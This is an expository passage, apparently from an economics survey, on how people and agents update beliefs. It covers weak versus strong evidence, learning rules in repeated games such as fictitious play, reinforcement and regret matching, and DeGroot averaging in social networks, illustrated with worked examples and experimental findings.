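### Weak and strong evidence

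Laboratory experiments find that people usually infer too little from evidence, yet in everyday life they often jump to conclusions, and share prices seem to swing too much. Base-rate neglect explains some of this discrepancy. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that it also arises because the experiments left out weak evidence. Earlier experiments with a single symmetric signal never used one that was less than 60% reliable.

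Their idea is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is. They make a rough estimate and, knowing that it is rough, shade it towards the strength of a typical piece of news. Weak news then seems stronger than it is, and strong news weaker. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, one version of the model gives

perceived strength = k × Sᵝ,

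with β between 0 and 1. In Grether's terms, c is large for weak evidence and shrinks as the evidence gets stronger.

Augenblick and colleagues tested this on 500 people online, who each saw single cards from one of two decks. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact calculation difficult and allowed for very weak signals. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but people treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The best-fitting values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which imply that people switch from overinference to underinference at a reliability of 64%. At these values, a card that should move someone from 50% to 51% moves her to about 52%, while one that should move her to 95% moves her only to 88%. The pattern also appeared in a second experiment with unequal priors.

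They also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of an imaginary professional game as it went on. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one in the fourth is much stronger evidence. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones.

Nobody knows what the correct probabilities were in real markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property of Bayesian beliefs that doesn't require them. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. For a Bayesian, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. For example, if someone starts at 50%, sees one card and then learns which deck it came from, her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0. If she moves correctly to 67% or 33% after the card, her average movement is also 0.25. If she overreacts and moves to 80%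 or 20%, her average movement is 0.33, because her belief has further to come back when she is wrong.

Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and to roughly twenty years of prices for S&P 500 index options. In both, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak. In the last two weeks before an option expired, the excess movement disappeared or reversed. This evidence is less direct than the card experiment, since market prices also reflect attitudes to risk and the time left is only a stand-in for the strength of the news. But finding the same pattern in such different settings is reassuring.

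### Complexity and forecasting

Whether people overreact or underreact can depend on the environment as well as on the strength of the evidence. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people who attend to whatever stands out, form a simplified picture of the problem, and then process that picture imprecisely. It predicts overreaction in complex environments, such as those with many possible states, and when signals are noisy or surprising, but underreaction in simple environments with precise signals. Decades of experiments with two urns or two decks of cards, which are about as simple as an environment can be, may therefore have made underinference look more universal than it is.

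People's errors also depend on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same signals and asked about either the underlying state or a future outcome. People underreacted when judging the state and overreacted when forecasting the outcome. A Bayesian agent derives the forecast from its belief about the state. After one *a* card, the chance of deck A is 67%, so the chance that the next card is an *a* is 56%. A person who answered 60% to both questions would be underreacting on the first and overreacting on the second. The two answers would also be inconsistent, because a 60% chance of deck A implies only a 53% chance of another *a*. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts for the two questions. An economist who uses c from urn experiments in a model of investors' forecasts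 could therefore get even the direction of the error wrong.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain these results with one model. The strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. Someone who neglects one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as Augenblick and colleagues found. But neglecting several features can make people too sensitive to another, so that they may overreact to both weak and strong signals. Their experiments support the model. Applying it requires more information than applying Grether's rule, because a theorist has to know which features people will notice before she can say whether c is above or below 1.

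## Learning from payoffs in repeated games

Unlike a deck of cards, an opponent in a game may change by learning while the agent learns. A Bayesian agent who plays a game repeatedly needs a prior over her opponent's strategies, where a strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins $1 from her if they don't. Over three rounds, a player could face 21 different histories, which allows about two million strategies even without randomising.

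Economists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round. But it isn't obvious that Bayesian agents who start by playing differently would learn to play this way.

### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

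In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that Bayesian players who know their own payoffs eventually predict each other accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It is enough for each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the opponent's actual strategy positive probability, however small.

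A very small grain can be enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Bob always plays heads, and Ann gives this a prior probability of one in a million and otherwise thinks he is tossing a fair coin. Each head doubles her odds that he always plays heads, so after 30 heads they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

John Nachbar points out in his survey *Belief Learning* that patient players can sustain a great many equilibria in a repeated game, so the theorem may not help much in predicting which actions they will take. The players also learn only about situations that arise, so someone who never betrays a partner may stay wrong for ever about how the partner would react.

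### Why the condition may be impossible to meet

No prior lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. Whatever method Ann uses to forecast Bob's next move, Bob could play tails whenever her method gives heads a probability of at least one half, and heads otherwise. Against this strategy, her forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. Her prior must therefore leave some strategies out, and the grain of truth condition requires that Bob's actual strategy not be one of them.

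Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether players can meet this requirement without having roughly coordinated on an equilibrium beforehand. In one of his examples, Ann wants two coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Each thinks that the other either always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility some weight. If Bob starts with tails, Ann can rule out "always heads", so her best reply is to play tails from then on. If Ann starts with heads, Bob's best reply is also to play tails from then on. Each player therefore waits for one round and then commits, which is a strategy that neither considered possible for the other.

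From the second round onwards both play tails, and Bob loses every time. He has seen Ann play both heads and tails, so he concludes that she is tossing a coin and that no other choice would do better. He can lose a thousand rounds in a row without doubting this, because his prior contains no other explanation.

Adding strategies to the prior doesn't solve the problem. If the players consider every strategy that depends on the last five rounds, the best reply requires a longer memory. If they consider all strategies, they can no longer learn to predict each other. Nachbar proved that this conflict arises in many games whenever the set of strategies players consider is "neutral". Roughly, a neutral set is equally broad for both players, doesn't depend on the payoffs, and includes trivial variants such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Some beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's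 condition, but caution and open-mindedness aren't enough to produce them.

Nachbar doesn't claim that learning must fail. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian agents can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where players want to match each other's actions.

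Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained a stronger negative result for games resembling matching pennies. In their example, the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on how the coins fell, such as ice cream for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose the players care only about the current round and both predict well. If Ann were sure to play heads, Bob would foresee it and play tails, and Ann would foresee that and play tails herself. At least one of them, say Bob, must therefore be randomising. A strictly rational player randomises only when two actions are equally good, so Bob's forecast of Ann's play must equal one particular number determined by his tastes. Only finitely many histories are possible by any point in the game, so he could have reached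 only finitely many forecasts. If his tastes can vary continuously, the chance that one of those forecasts exactly equals the required number is zero. So in every round, at least one player predicts badly.

Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about the future, and to every learning rule based on observed actions, Bayesian or not. They consider slightly perturbed versions of zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. They prove that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the opponent's behaviour and play never settles close to equilibrium.

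The proof depends on players responding to even the smallest difference between two payoffs. The theorem does not apply to people who sometimes pick the slightly worse action, so it is more informative about perfect rationality as an ideal than about how real games turn out. Average play may also look like an equilibrium to an outside observer even though neither player can predict the other.

### Fictitious play

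Many theorists have given players simpler rules instead. In fictitious play, a player counts her opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and chooses her best reply to them. She needs to know her own payoffs and see her opponent's actions, but doesn't need to know her opponent's payoffs. George Brown proposed the method around 1950 to calculate the value of zero-sum games.

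In fictitious play, the player usually starts with some imaginary observations. If Ann starts with one head and one tail, and Bob then plays seven heads in ten rounds, she gives heads a probability of 8/12, or two-thirds, and plays heads herself. A Bayesian agent would make the same forecast if she thought Bob was tossing a biased coin and initially considered every bias equally likely. Fictitious play is therefore Bayesian updating with a misspecified model. Ann assumes Bob's probabilities never change, but if he follows the same rule, he is reacting to her.

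In many games, the frequencies of the players' actions still approach an equilibrium under the rule. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, credits Julia Robinson with the proof for two-person zero-sum games and Koichi Miyasawa with the proof for games where each player has two actions. Berger proves the result for a continuous-time version of the rule in games where one player has two actions and the other has any number, apart from some games with tied payoffs. Other proofs cover games in which the players' interests coincide and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating bad actions.

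Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in zero-sum games its error would shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice among n actions. If ties are broken unfavourably, the error may shrink only in proportion to t^(−1/n). With ten actions, halving it could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

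Even when the frequencies converge, the players may do badly. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet, and each day they go to either the café or the park. They get 1 each if they meet and 0 if they don't. Ann starts with imaginary counts of 1.5 for seeing Bob at the café and 1 for the park, while Bob starts with 1 for seeing Ann at the café and 1.5 for the park. On the first day she goes to the café and he goes to the park. Ann's counts are now 1.5 and 2, so she tries the park, but Bob's are 2 and 1.5, so he tries the café. They keep swapping places every day and never meet. Each spends half the time in each place, as in the equilibrium where both toss a coin, but in that equilibrium they would meet half the time.

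Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, show that in some coordination games even the frequencies of play fail to converge. They also show that players eventually coordinate if they forget the distant past and their choices include small random disturbances.

The classic example of fictitious play failing to converge comes from Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). In one version of the game, Ann and Bob each choose one of three places arranged in a ring. Ann wants to be where Bob is, and Bob wants to be one place ahead of Ann. In the only equilibrium, both choose each place a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they stay in the same place until Bob's count of Ann's past choices makes moving ahead his best reply. They then stay one place apart until Ann's count of Bob's choices makes following him her best reply. Each run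 is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. A full cycle has six runs, so each cycle takes about ten times as long as the last, and the frequencies never settle down. The players never notice this pattern, though an observer soon would.

People seem to play closer to equilibrium than learning theory predicts. In the experiments in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two games with three actions each. The theory predicts that equilibrium is unstable in one of these games. Play cycled strongly, but on average it was close to equilibrium in both.

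### Reinforcement

A player can also learn without thinking about the opponent at all. In the reinforcement rule of Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, each action has a number called its propensity, and the player chooses each action with probability

propensity of the action / sum of all propensities.

After each round, the player adds the payoff she received to the propensity of the action she took. Suppose two actions both start with a propensity of 10, and she takes the first and gets 5. Its propensity rises to 15 out of a total of 25, so she will take it next time with probability 60%.

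Under reinforcement learning, a player needs to know only her own past actions and payoffs. She adds each payoff to the propensity of the action that earned it, and she chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. As Ianni (2002) explains, the rule combines two regularities from psychology, that people repeat actions that have paid well and that learning curves are steepest at the beginning. Learning slows because propensities accumulate. If two actions each have a propensity of 100, a payoff of 5 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to only about 51%.

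Roth and Erev tested rules of this kind on three games with similar theoretical predictions. With experience, people moved towards the predicted outcome in two of them, but not in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. In theory she should accept almost any offer, and reinforcement helps to explain why people don't learn to do so. Someone who rejects $1 out of $10 gives up only $1, so she learns to accept slowly. A proposer who has $1 turned down loses the $6 he might have kept by offering $4. Proposers therefore stop making low offers before the other players have learned to accept them.

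The rule's main weakness is that the player ignores what other actions would have earned. If she earned 5 and can see that the other action would have earned 50, she still becomes more likely to repeat the first. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 20 would at least be dissatisfied with 5. The rule's predictions also depend on the units of the payoffs. If the theorist entered a $5 payoff as 500 cents without rescaling the starting propensities, the probability of repeating the action would jump to 98%.

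### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined reinforcement and fictitious play in one formula. Each action has an attraction A, and N measures how much experience the player has. After each round,

new N = ρ × old N + 1

new A = (φ × old N × old A + w × payoff) / new N.

The weight w is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action, where the payoff is what that action would have earned. Suppose the player earned 5 and would have earned 8 from the other action. She credits the two actions with 5 and 0 if δ = 0, as under reinforcement, with 5 and 4 if δ = ½, and with 5 and 8 if δ = 1. The parameters φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. In the next round, the player is more likely to choose an action with a higher attraction.

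Setting δ and ρ to 0 gives cumulative reinforcement. Setting δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ makes the attractions equal to the expected payoffs under fictitious play, with older rounds counting for less if φ is below 1. This equivalence is surprising because fictitious play is a rule about beliefs, while here the player records the opponent's actions only through the payoffs that each of the player's own actions earned or would have earned.

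Under experience-weighted attraction learning, the player needs more information than under plain reinforcement, since she has to work out what she would have earned from the actions she didn't choose. The theorist has to choose three parameters, and a fourth for how strongly attractions affect choices. Because fictitious play is a special case of the rule, some parameter values can also produce Shapley's cycle.

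### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule with a much more general guarantee. For each alternative to her last action, the player calculates how much more she would have earned by playing it in every past round where she played that last action. Her regret is this gain divided by the total number of rounds so far. She then switches to each action that would have earned more with a probability proportional to its regret, and otherwise repeats her last action.

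Suppose Ann has played 100 rounds of matching pennies and has just played heads. She has played heads 60 times, winning 24 and losing 36, for a net loss of $12. Tails would have won $12 in those rounds, which is $24 more, so her regret averaged over all 100 rounds is $0.24. Her probability of switching to tails in the next round is this regret divided by a constant, which must be large enough to leave some chance of playing heads again. With a constant of 3, the probability is 8%.

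If all players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light gives each player a private recommendation, and no player can gain by deviating from her recommendation if the others follow theirs. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. If both wait, they get 6 each, and if both go, they get 0. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The light picks "both wait", "only Ann goes" or "only Bob goes" with equal probability.

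If the light signals Ann to wait, Bob is equally likely to be waiting or going. She expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from waiting and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going, so she waits. If it signals her to go, she knows that Bob is waiting, so she goes and gets 7 rather than 6. Each driver's expected payoff is 5, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise without a signal.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem rules out less than a proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium would. Players who use regret matching have no outside signal such as a traffic light, but they all see the same history of play, which can coordinate them in a similar way. The theorem also doesn't imply that play will settle on any single correlated equilibrium.

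The chance of staying put is essential. If players always switched whenever another action looked better, Ann and Bob could keep swapping between the café and the park forever without meeting. Because each sometimes stays put, sooner or later only one of them switches and they meet.

Hart and Mas-Colell also discuss the no-regret property, which James Hannan first showed to be achievable in 1957. A rule has this property if, whatever the opponents do, the player's long-run average payoff is at least as high as any single fixed action would have earned. This makes the property useful for modelling agents without a prior, including the audience in some models of persuasion. Under one simple no-regret rule, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more they would have earned by always taking it, and never chooses actions that would have earned less.

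Opponents who know that a player is using the rule in the main theorem can keep her regrets from vanishing. Hart and Mas-Colell give a variant that prevents this, but it requires the player to solve a system of equations in every round. Under this variant, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds played, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. They also describe a version for players who see only their own payoffs. These players estimate what an action would have earned in other rounds by using their payoffs from the rounds in which they took it.

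### How the rules fit laboratory play

Erev and Roth (1998) collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires randomising, and added one of their own. They measured fit by the average squared difference between predicted and actual proportions of each action. To test prediction, they simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. A one-parameter reinforcement rule consistently did better than equilibrium. Adding forgetting and occasional experimentation improved the predictions, but so did making the players more rational, as in a probabilistic version of fictitious play.

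Learning rules can fairly easily predict play better than equilibrium does, because in these games equilibrium predicts the same proportions in the first round as in the last. It is harder to tell whether players learn by reinforcement or by forming beliefs. In matching pennies, for instance, a player who wins with heads becomes more inclined to play heads under either rule. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) used games with four or six actions. They found that players' choices followed the average payoffs of their past actions, and they found little evidence that players chose best replies to their beliefs.

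Camerer and Ho tested the combined rule on three kinds of game: constant-sum games, a coordination game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice, and a game of guessing a fraction of the group's average guess. They measured each model's fit by the probability it assigned to people's actual choices. They estimated δ at around 0.5, so people seemed to give forgone payoffs about half as much weight as payoffs they received. The combined rule usually fit the choices better than either reinforcement or fictitious play.

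A rule that contains two others as special cases can't fit the same data worse than they do, so a better fit isn't by itself evidence for the rule. Camerer and Ho therefore estimated the parameters on part of the data and predicted the rest. Extra parameters can make such predictions worse if they mainly fit noise, and in some constant-sum games the belief-based rules did predict better. This test only partly answers the objection, because the data they held back came from the same experiments and the best values of φ and ρ varied from game to game. Anyone predicting play in a new game still has to guess them, just as they would have to guess c in Grether's rule. Erev and Roth's method of predicting one experiment from the others is a harder test.

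Having few parameters doesn't settle which learning rule is right. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Sarin and Vahid (2001) fitted the data from Erev and Roth's experiments better with a different one-parameter model, in which players choose the action they expect to give the highest payoff.

Belief-based rules may also have done badly in some comparisons because researchers had to guess what the players believed. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* reports an experiment in which people played a constant-sum game with two actions for 60 rounds, stated their beliefs in every round, and were paid for accuracy. A model that used these stated beliefs fitted individual choices far better than either reinforcement or experience-weighted attraction. This is some evidence that people act on beliefs about their opponents, even if past frequencies are a poor guide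 to those beliefs. But the model used information that the other two lacked, and a theorist who wants to predict play in advance won't have it.

### What a player using these rules would miss

None of these rules requires a prior over strategies, and a theorist can simulate any of them in a few lines of code. But players who follow them overlook things that a person would notice. Suppose Bob alternates between heads and tails for a hundred rounds. A person who noticed the pattern would win every round. Under fictitious play, Ann concludes that he is tossing a fair coin. Under regret matching, she can play heads every time, break even, and feel almost no regret, because always playing tails would have done no better. The no-regret property compares her payoff only with what she would have earned by playing the same action in every round.

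The players also ignore their opponents' payoffs, even when they know them. Someone who knew that Bob wanted to be one place ahead of her could work out where he would go next without waiting for the counts to shift. *Belief Learning* reports a later proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that no learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's behaviour doesn't depend on the others' payoffs and the players' memory is limited in a certain way. Similarly, unless Bayesian agents' beliefs take account of each other's payoffs, in some games they can't choose best replies and also learn to predict each other.

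## Averaging the opinions of neighbours

Players in a repeated game can learn from their payoff in each round, but people who only exchange opinions often get no such feedback. A farmer who asks her neighbours about a new seed won't find out who was right until the harvest. In the meantime, she could adopt an average of their opinions. Economists call this the DeGroot rule, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who described it in 1974, although sociologists had worked with similar rules since the 1950s.

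### Three people in a line

Under the DeGroot rule, each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' latest opinions:

new opinion of i = sum over j of (weight i gives to j × old opinion of j).

Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are estimating what share of the new seeds will germinate. Bob talks to both women, but they don't talk to each other. Ann gives a weight of ½ to her own estimate and ½ to Bob's, and Carol does the same. Bob gives ½ to his own estimate and ¼ to each of the women's.

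| Round | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.506 |
| Long run | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions:

¼ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.525.

These weights measure each person's influence. A person's influence is the sum of the listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives to that person. Bob gets ½ × ¼ from Ann, ½ × ¼ from Carol and ½ × ½ from himself, which adds up to ½. If the three estimates are equally precise, the best way to combine them is the plain average, 0.6. The group's estimate ends up lower because Bob's counts twice as much as each of the others, only because he is in the middle of the network.

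Opinions don't always converge. For example, two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright will keep swapping opinions for ever. Golub and Jackson (2007) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that a group reaches a consensus if everyone can hear everyone else, directly or indirectly, and the network has no rigid cycle of this kind. Whoever holds the highest opinion eventually hears a lower one, and whoever holds the lowest hears a higher one, so the gap closes.

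### Counting the same opinion twice

When Ann first hears Bob's opinion, she has two equally good estimates, so she is right to average them with a weight of ½ on each. Her mistake in the next round is to treat Bob's new opinion as entirely new information, when it already contains his old opinion and her own, both of which she has counted. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. It implies that people's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are.

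Bayesian agents who knew the network would avoid the problem. Bob has heard all three estimates after one round, so he would announce 0.6. Ann and Carol would know this and copy him.

The bias would remain even if Bob gave all three estimates a weight of ⅓, as he should in the first round. The group would end up at 0.557. To reach 0.6, Ann and Carol would also each have to give her own estimate a weight of ⅔ and Bob's only ⅓, although his is as good as theirs. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that a group of a given size reaches the best estimate only if its weights satisfy an exact condition, which Golub and Jackson describe as a "knife-edge restriction".

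A group that misses the best estimate because of double counting may lose little accuracy. If each person's error has a variance of 1, the plain average of three estimates has an error variance of 0.333, and the average that counts Bob's estimate twice has an error variance of 0.375.

DeMarzo and colleagues also used persuasion bias to explain why people's opinions on many issues often line up from left to right. Among the three farmers, for example, Bob is exactly halfway between Ann and Carol from the first round onwards, whatever opinions they started with. If they also discussed taxes and immigration, he would be halfway between them on those too.

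Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, tested persuasion bias in the laboratory with networks of four people who could pass on exact numbers. The participants' final estimates showed double counting. People had more influence if many others listened to them, but also if they listened to many others, so the standard account of influence was incomplete. Not every later experiment has found this effect of listening.

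### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson asked when double counting stops mattering as a group grows. In their model, each agent's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They proved that the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The error in the consensus is the average of everyone's errors, weighted by influence. If everyone's error has the same variance, the variance of the consensus error is at most that variance times the largest influence. If nobody's influence exceeds 1%, the consensus has at most 1% of the variance of a single estimate. If one person's influence stays at ⅓ however large the group becomes, a third of that person's error remains in the consensus.

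When listening is mutual and people give equal weight to everyone they listen to, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to. Suppose the villagers listen only to themselves and the shopkeeper, who listens to everyone. The shopkeeper's influence is about ⅓, whether in a village of a hundred or a city of a million. If the villagers instead stand in a ring and listen to themselves and the person on either side, everyone has the same influence, and the opinion a large village settles on is very close to the truth.

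The shopkeeper's village reaches its inaccurate consensus quickly, while the ring is extremely slow to agree. In a ring of 1,000 people, the most persistent differences of opinion take about 50,000 rounds to halve. Golub and Jackson note that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy. A group can therefore satisfy their condition and still be far from the truth throughout any period an economist would study.

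A small group can also keep a large population from learning the truth if everyone gives it some attention, even indirectly. Bayesian agents have a similar weakness, as the "royal family" example showed, but averagers are easier to mislead. Golub and Jackson compare their result with a model of rational agents by Daron Acemoglu and others, in which a small group can prevent learning only if it provides all the information that a very large group receives.

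The condition also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), most people may start without one and take it from those who have one. The weight of a starting opinion then depends on how many people are closer to its holder than to anyone else who started with an opinion, and on how well connected those people are. The opinion of someone surrounded by others who started with opinions may get very little weight, so people in a network that satisfies Golub and Jackson's condition can still end up using only a fraction of the available information.

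### What the averager forgets

Ann might average for many reasons, and we can't tell from the rule alone which assumptions about her it requires. In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) worked out these assumptions for agents who see their neighbours' probabilities in every period and also receive private signals, which they process by Bayes' rule.

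Their main assumption is imperfect recall. Ann treats her neighbours' current beliefs as if they summarised all the information available to her, and ignores how those beliefs came about. A Bayesian agent would instead compare Bob's belief today with his belief yesterday to work out what he has just learned.

Molavi and colleagues add three more assumptions:

- The names of the states don't matter.
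- If a neighbour becomes more confident in a state, so does Ann.
- When Ann compares two states, she uses only her neighbours' relative beliefs about those two.

With at least three states, these assumptions leave only one family of rules, in which Ann takes a weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's odds. The DeGroot rule, in which she averages the probabilities themselves, comes from replacing the last assumption with the assumption that Ann's belief in a state depends only on her own and her neighbours' beliefs in that state.

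If Bob has ruled a state out, Ann rules it out too under the logarithmic rule, as a Bayesian agent would. Under the DeGroot rule with equal weights, she only halves the probability she gives it. In an earlier draft, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2015), Molavi and colleagues therefore called the DeGroot rule a "double deviation from Bayesian rationality". The later version qualifies this by showing that Bayesian agents satisfy the assumptions behind the logarithmic rule, apart from imperfect recall, only in certain networks. Even in those networks, they may give old reports a negative weight to subtract information they have already counted.

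Imperfect recall differs from persuasion bias because it can make people react too little as well as too much. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw one *a* card in the two-deck problem, so each has odds of 2 to 1 on deck A. If each multiplies their own odds by the other's, both reach 4 to 1, which is what the two cards together justify. But if they repeat this without drawing another card, they get 16 to 1, and then 256 to 1. If they average instead, they stay at 2 to 1 and ignore that they have two cards between them. Averaging suits estimates of a quantity, such as the share of seeds that germinate, better than it suits probabilities based on separate evidence.

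Fresh evidence can make up for this. Molavi and colleagues prove that both the DeGroot rule and the logarithmic rule eventually lead everyone to the truth if informative signals keep arriving somewhere in the network, each person's weights add up to 1, and people don't stop listening to each other too quickly. If the weights in the logarithmic rule add up to more than 1, the group amplifies early signals and may become certain of something false. If they add up to less than 1, old evidence loses influence and people stay unsure for ever.

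### Villagers and students

The best evidence on whether people average their neighbours' opinions or reason like Bayesian agents comes from an experiment that Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri report in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020). They ran it with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City, in 2017.

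The villagers played in groups of seven. The experimenters showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones and the other with the colours reversed, and picked one at random. Each player privately saw one ball from it, whose colour matched the bag's majority colour with probability 5/7. In every round, all seven guessed which bag it was and then saw the guesses of their neighbours in a network. They had a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of the guesses they had seen. A game lasted six rounds on average. Each group played three games, each on a different network, and players could earn a little less than a day's wage.

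Since people could report only a colour, Chandrasekhar and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of the DeGroot rule. An averager adopts the majority colour among their own and their neighbours' last guesses, and keeps their old guess in a tie. A Bayesian agent also follows this majority in the second round, so the two types differ only in later rounds, and the networks made those differences easy to see.

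One difference involves clans, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues define as groups whose members each have at least as many links inside the group as outside. Suppose a member has two neighbours inside the clan and two outside. Once the clan agrees, that member always counts at least three votes for its view, including their own, and at most two against. If a clan of averagers agrees on the wrong colour, its members will therefore never change their minds.

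Other differences arise when one person hears everyone that another person hears, as Bob does with Ann. If everyone is Bayesian, Ann should copy Bob's previous guess from the third round on. Bob should ignore Ann after her first guess, because it told him the colour of her ball and he hears everyone else she hears. A Bayesian agent who has worked out which colour most of the seven people saw should never switch again.

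| Behaviour | Predicted frequency | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan stuck to a wrong guess that Bayesian agents would have changed | 100% if all are averagers | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who heard everyone they heard | 0% if all are Bayesian | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone reacted to a neighbour who had nothing new to tell them | 0% for a Bayesian agent | 93.1% | 61.4% |
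| Someone who could tell what most people saw switched when the DeGroot rule said to | 0% for a Bayesian agent | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The villagers behaved almost exactly like averagers, while the students fell somewhere between averagers and Bayesians. Failing to copy a better-informed neighbour is the weakest evidence of the four, because a Bayesian who suspects the neighbour is an averager may also have good reason not to copy.

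Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated what mix of the two types best explained all the guesses, assuming that the Bayesian agents knew the mix. They estimated that 10% of the villagers were Bayesian (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% of the students were (standard error 18). These estimates are rough, and the gap between them is less than two standard errors. The difference in how often clans got stuck is much clearer, even though there were only 33 cases among the students.

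Carelessness doesn't explain the gap. In the second round, when both types should follow the majority, villagers and students each failed to do so about 13% of the time. These mistakes do cause a problem for the estimates, because the Bayesian agents in the model assume that nobody makes any. By the fourth round, at least one such agent would have seen something it considered impossible in 58% of sessions. An agent who allowed for mistakes might sensibly pay some attention to a neighbour's later guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues couldn't test this version because it would take too much computation. If their simplest Bayesian model took one second to run, a version with mistakes would take about 377 million years.

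### Why one rule doesn't fit everyone

An economist who measured learning in the villages and applied the result to the students would expect wrong clans to stay wrong about 95% of the time, but the students' clans did so 30% of the time. Applying the students' result to the villages would produce an equally large error. A model with a mixture of types has the same problem, because the share of Bayesian agents also varies from place to place, like the weight c in Grether's rule. The experiment did not establish what caused the difference between the two groups. The students had much more education, but they also differed from the villagers in age, surroundings and probably familiarity with such puzzles.

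Whether people learn like Bayesian agents or more naively depends on the network as well as on the people. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people in groups of three behaved much like Bayesian agents. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that more people fitted the rational model than a naive one when everyone could see all earlier choices, but that the naive model fitted better in a more complicated network. People may reason more carefully when the problem is simple enough to make the effort worthwhile.

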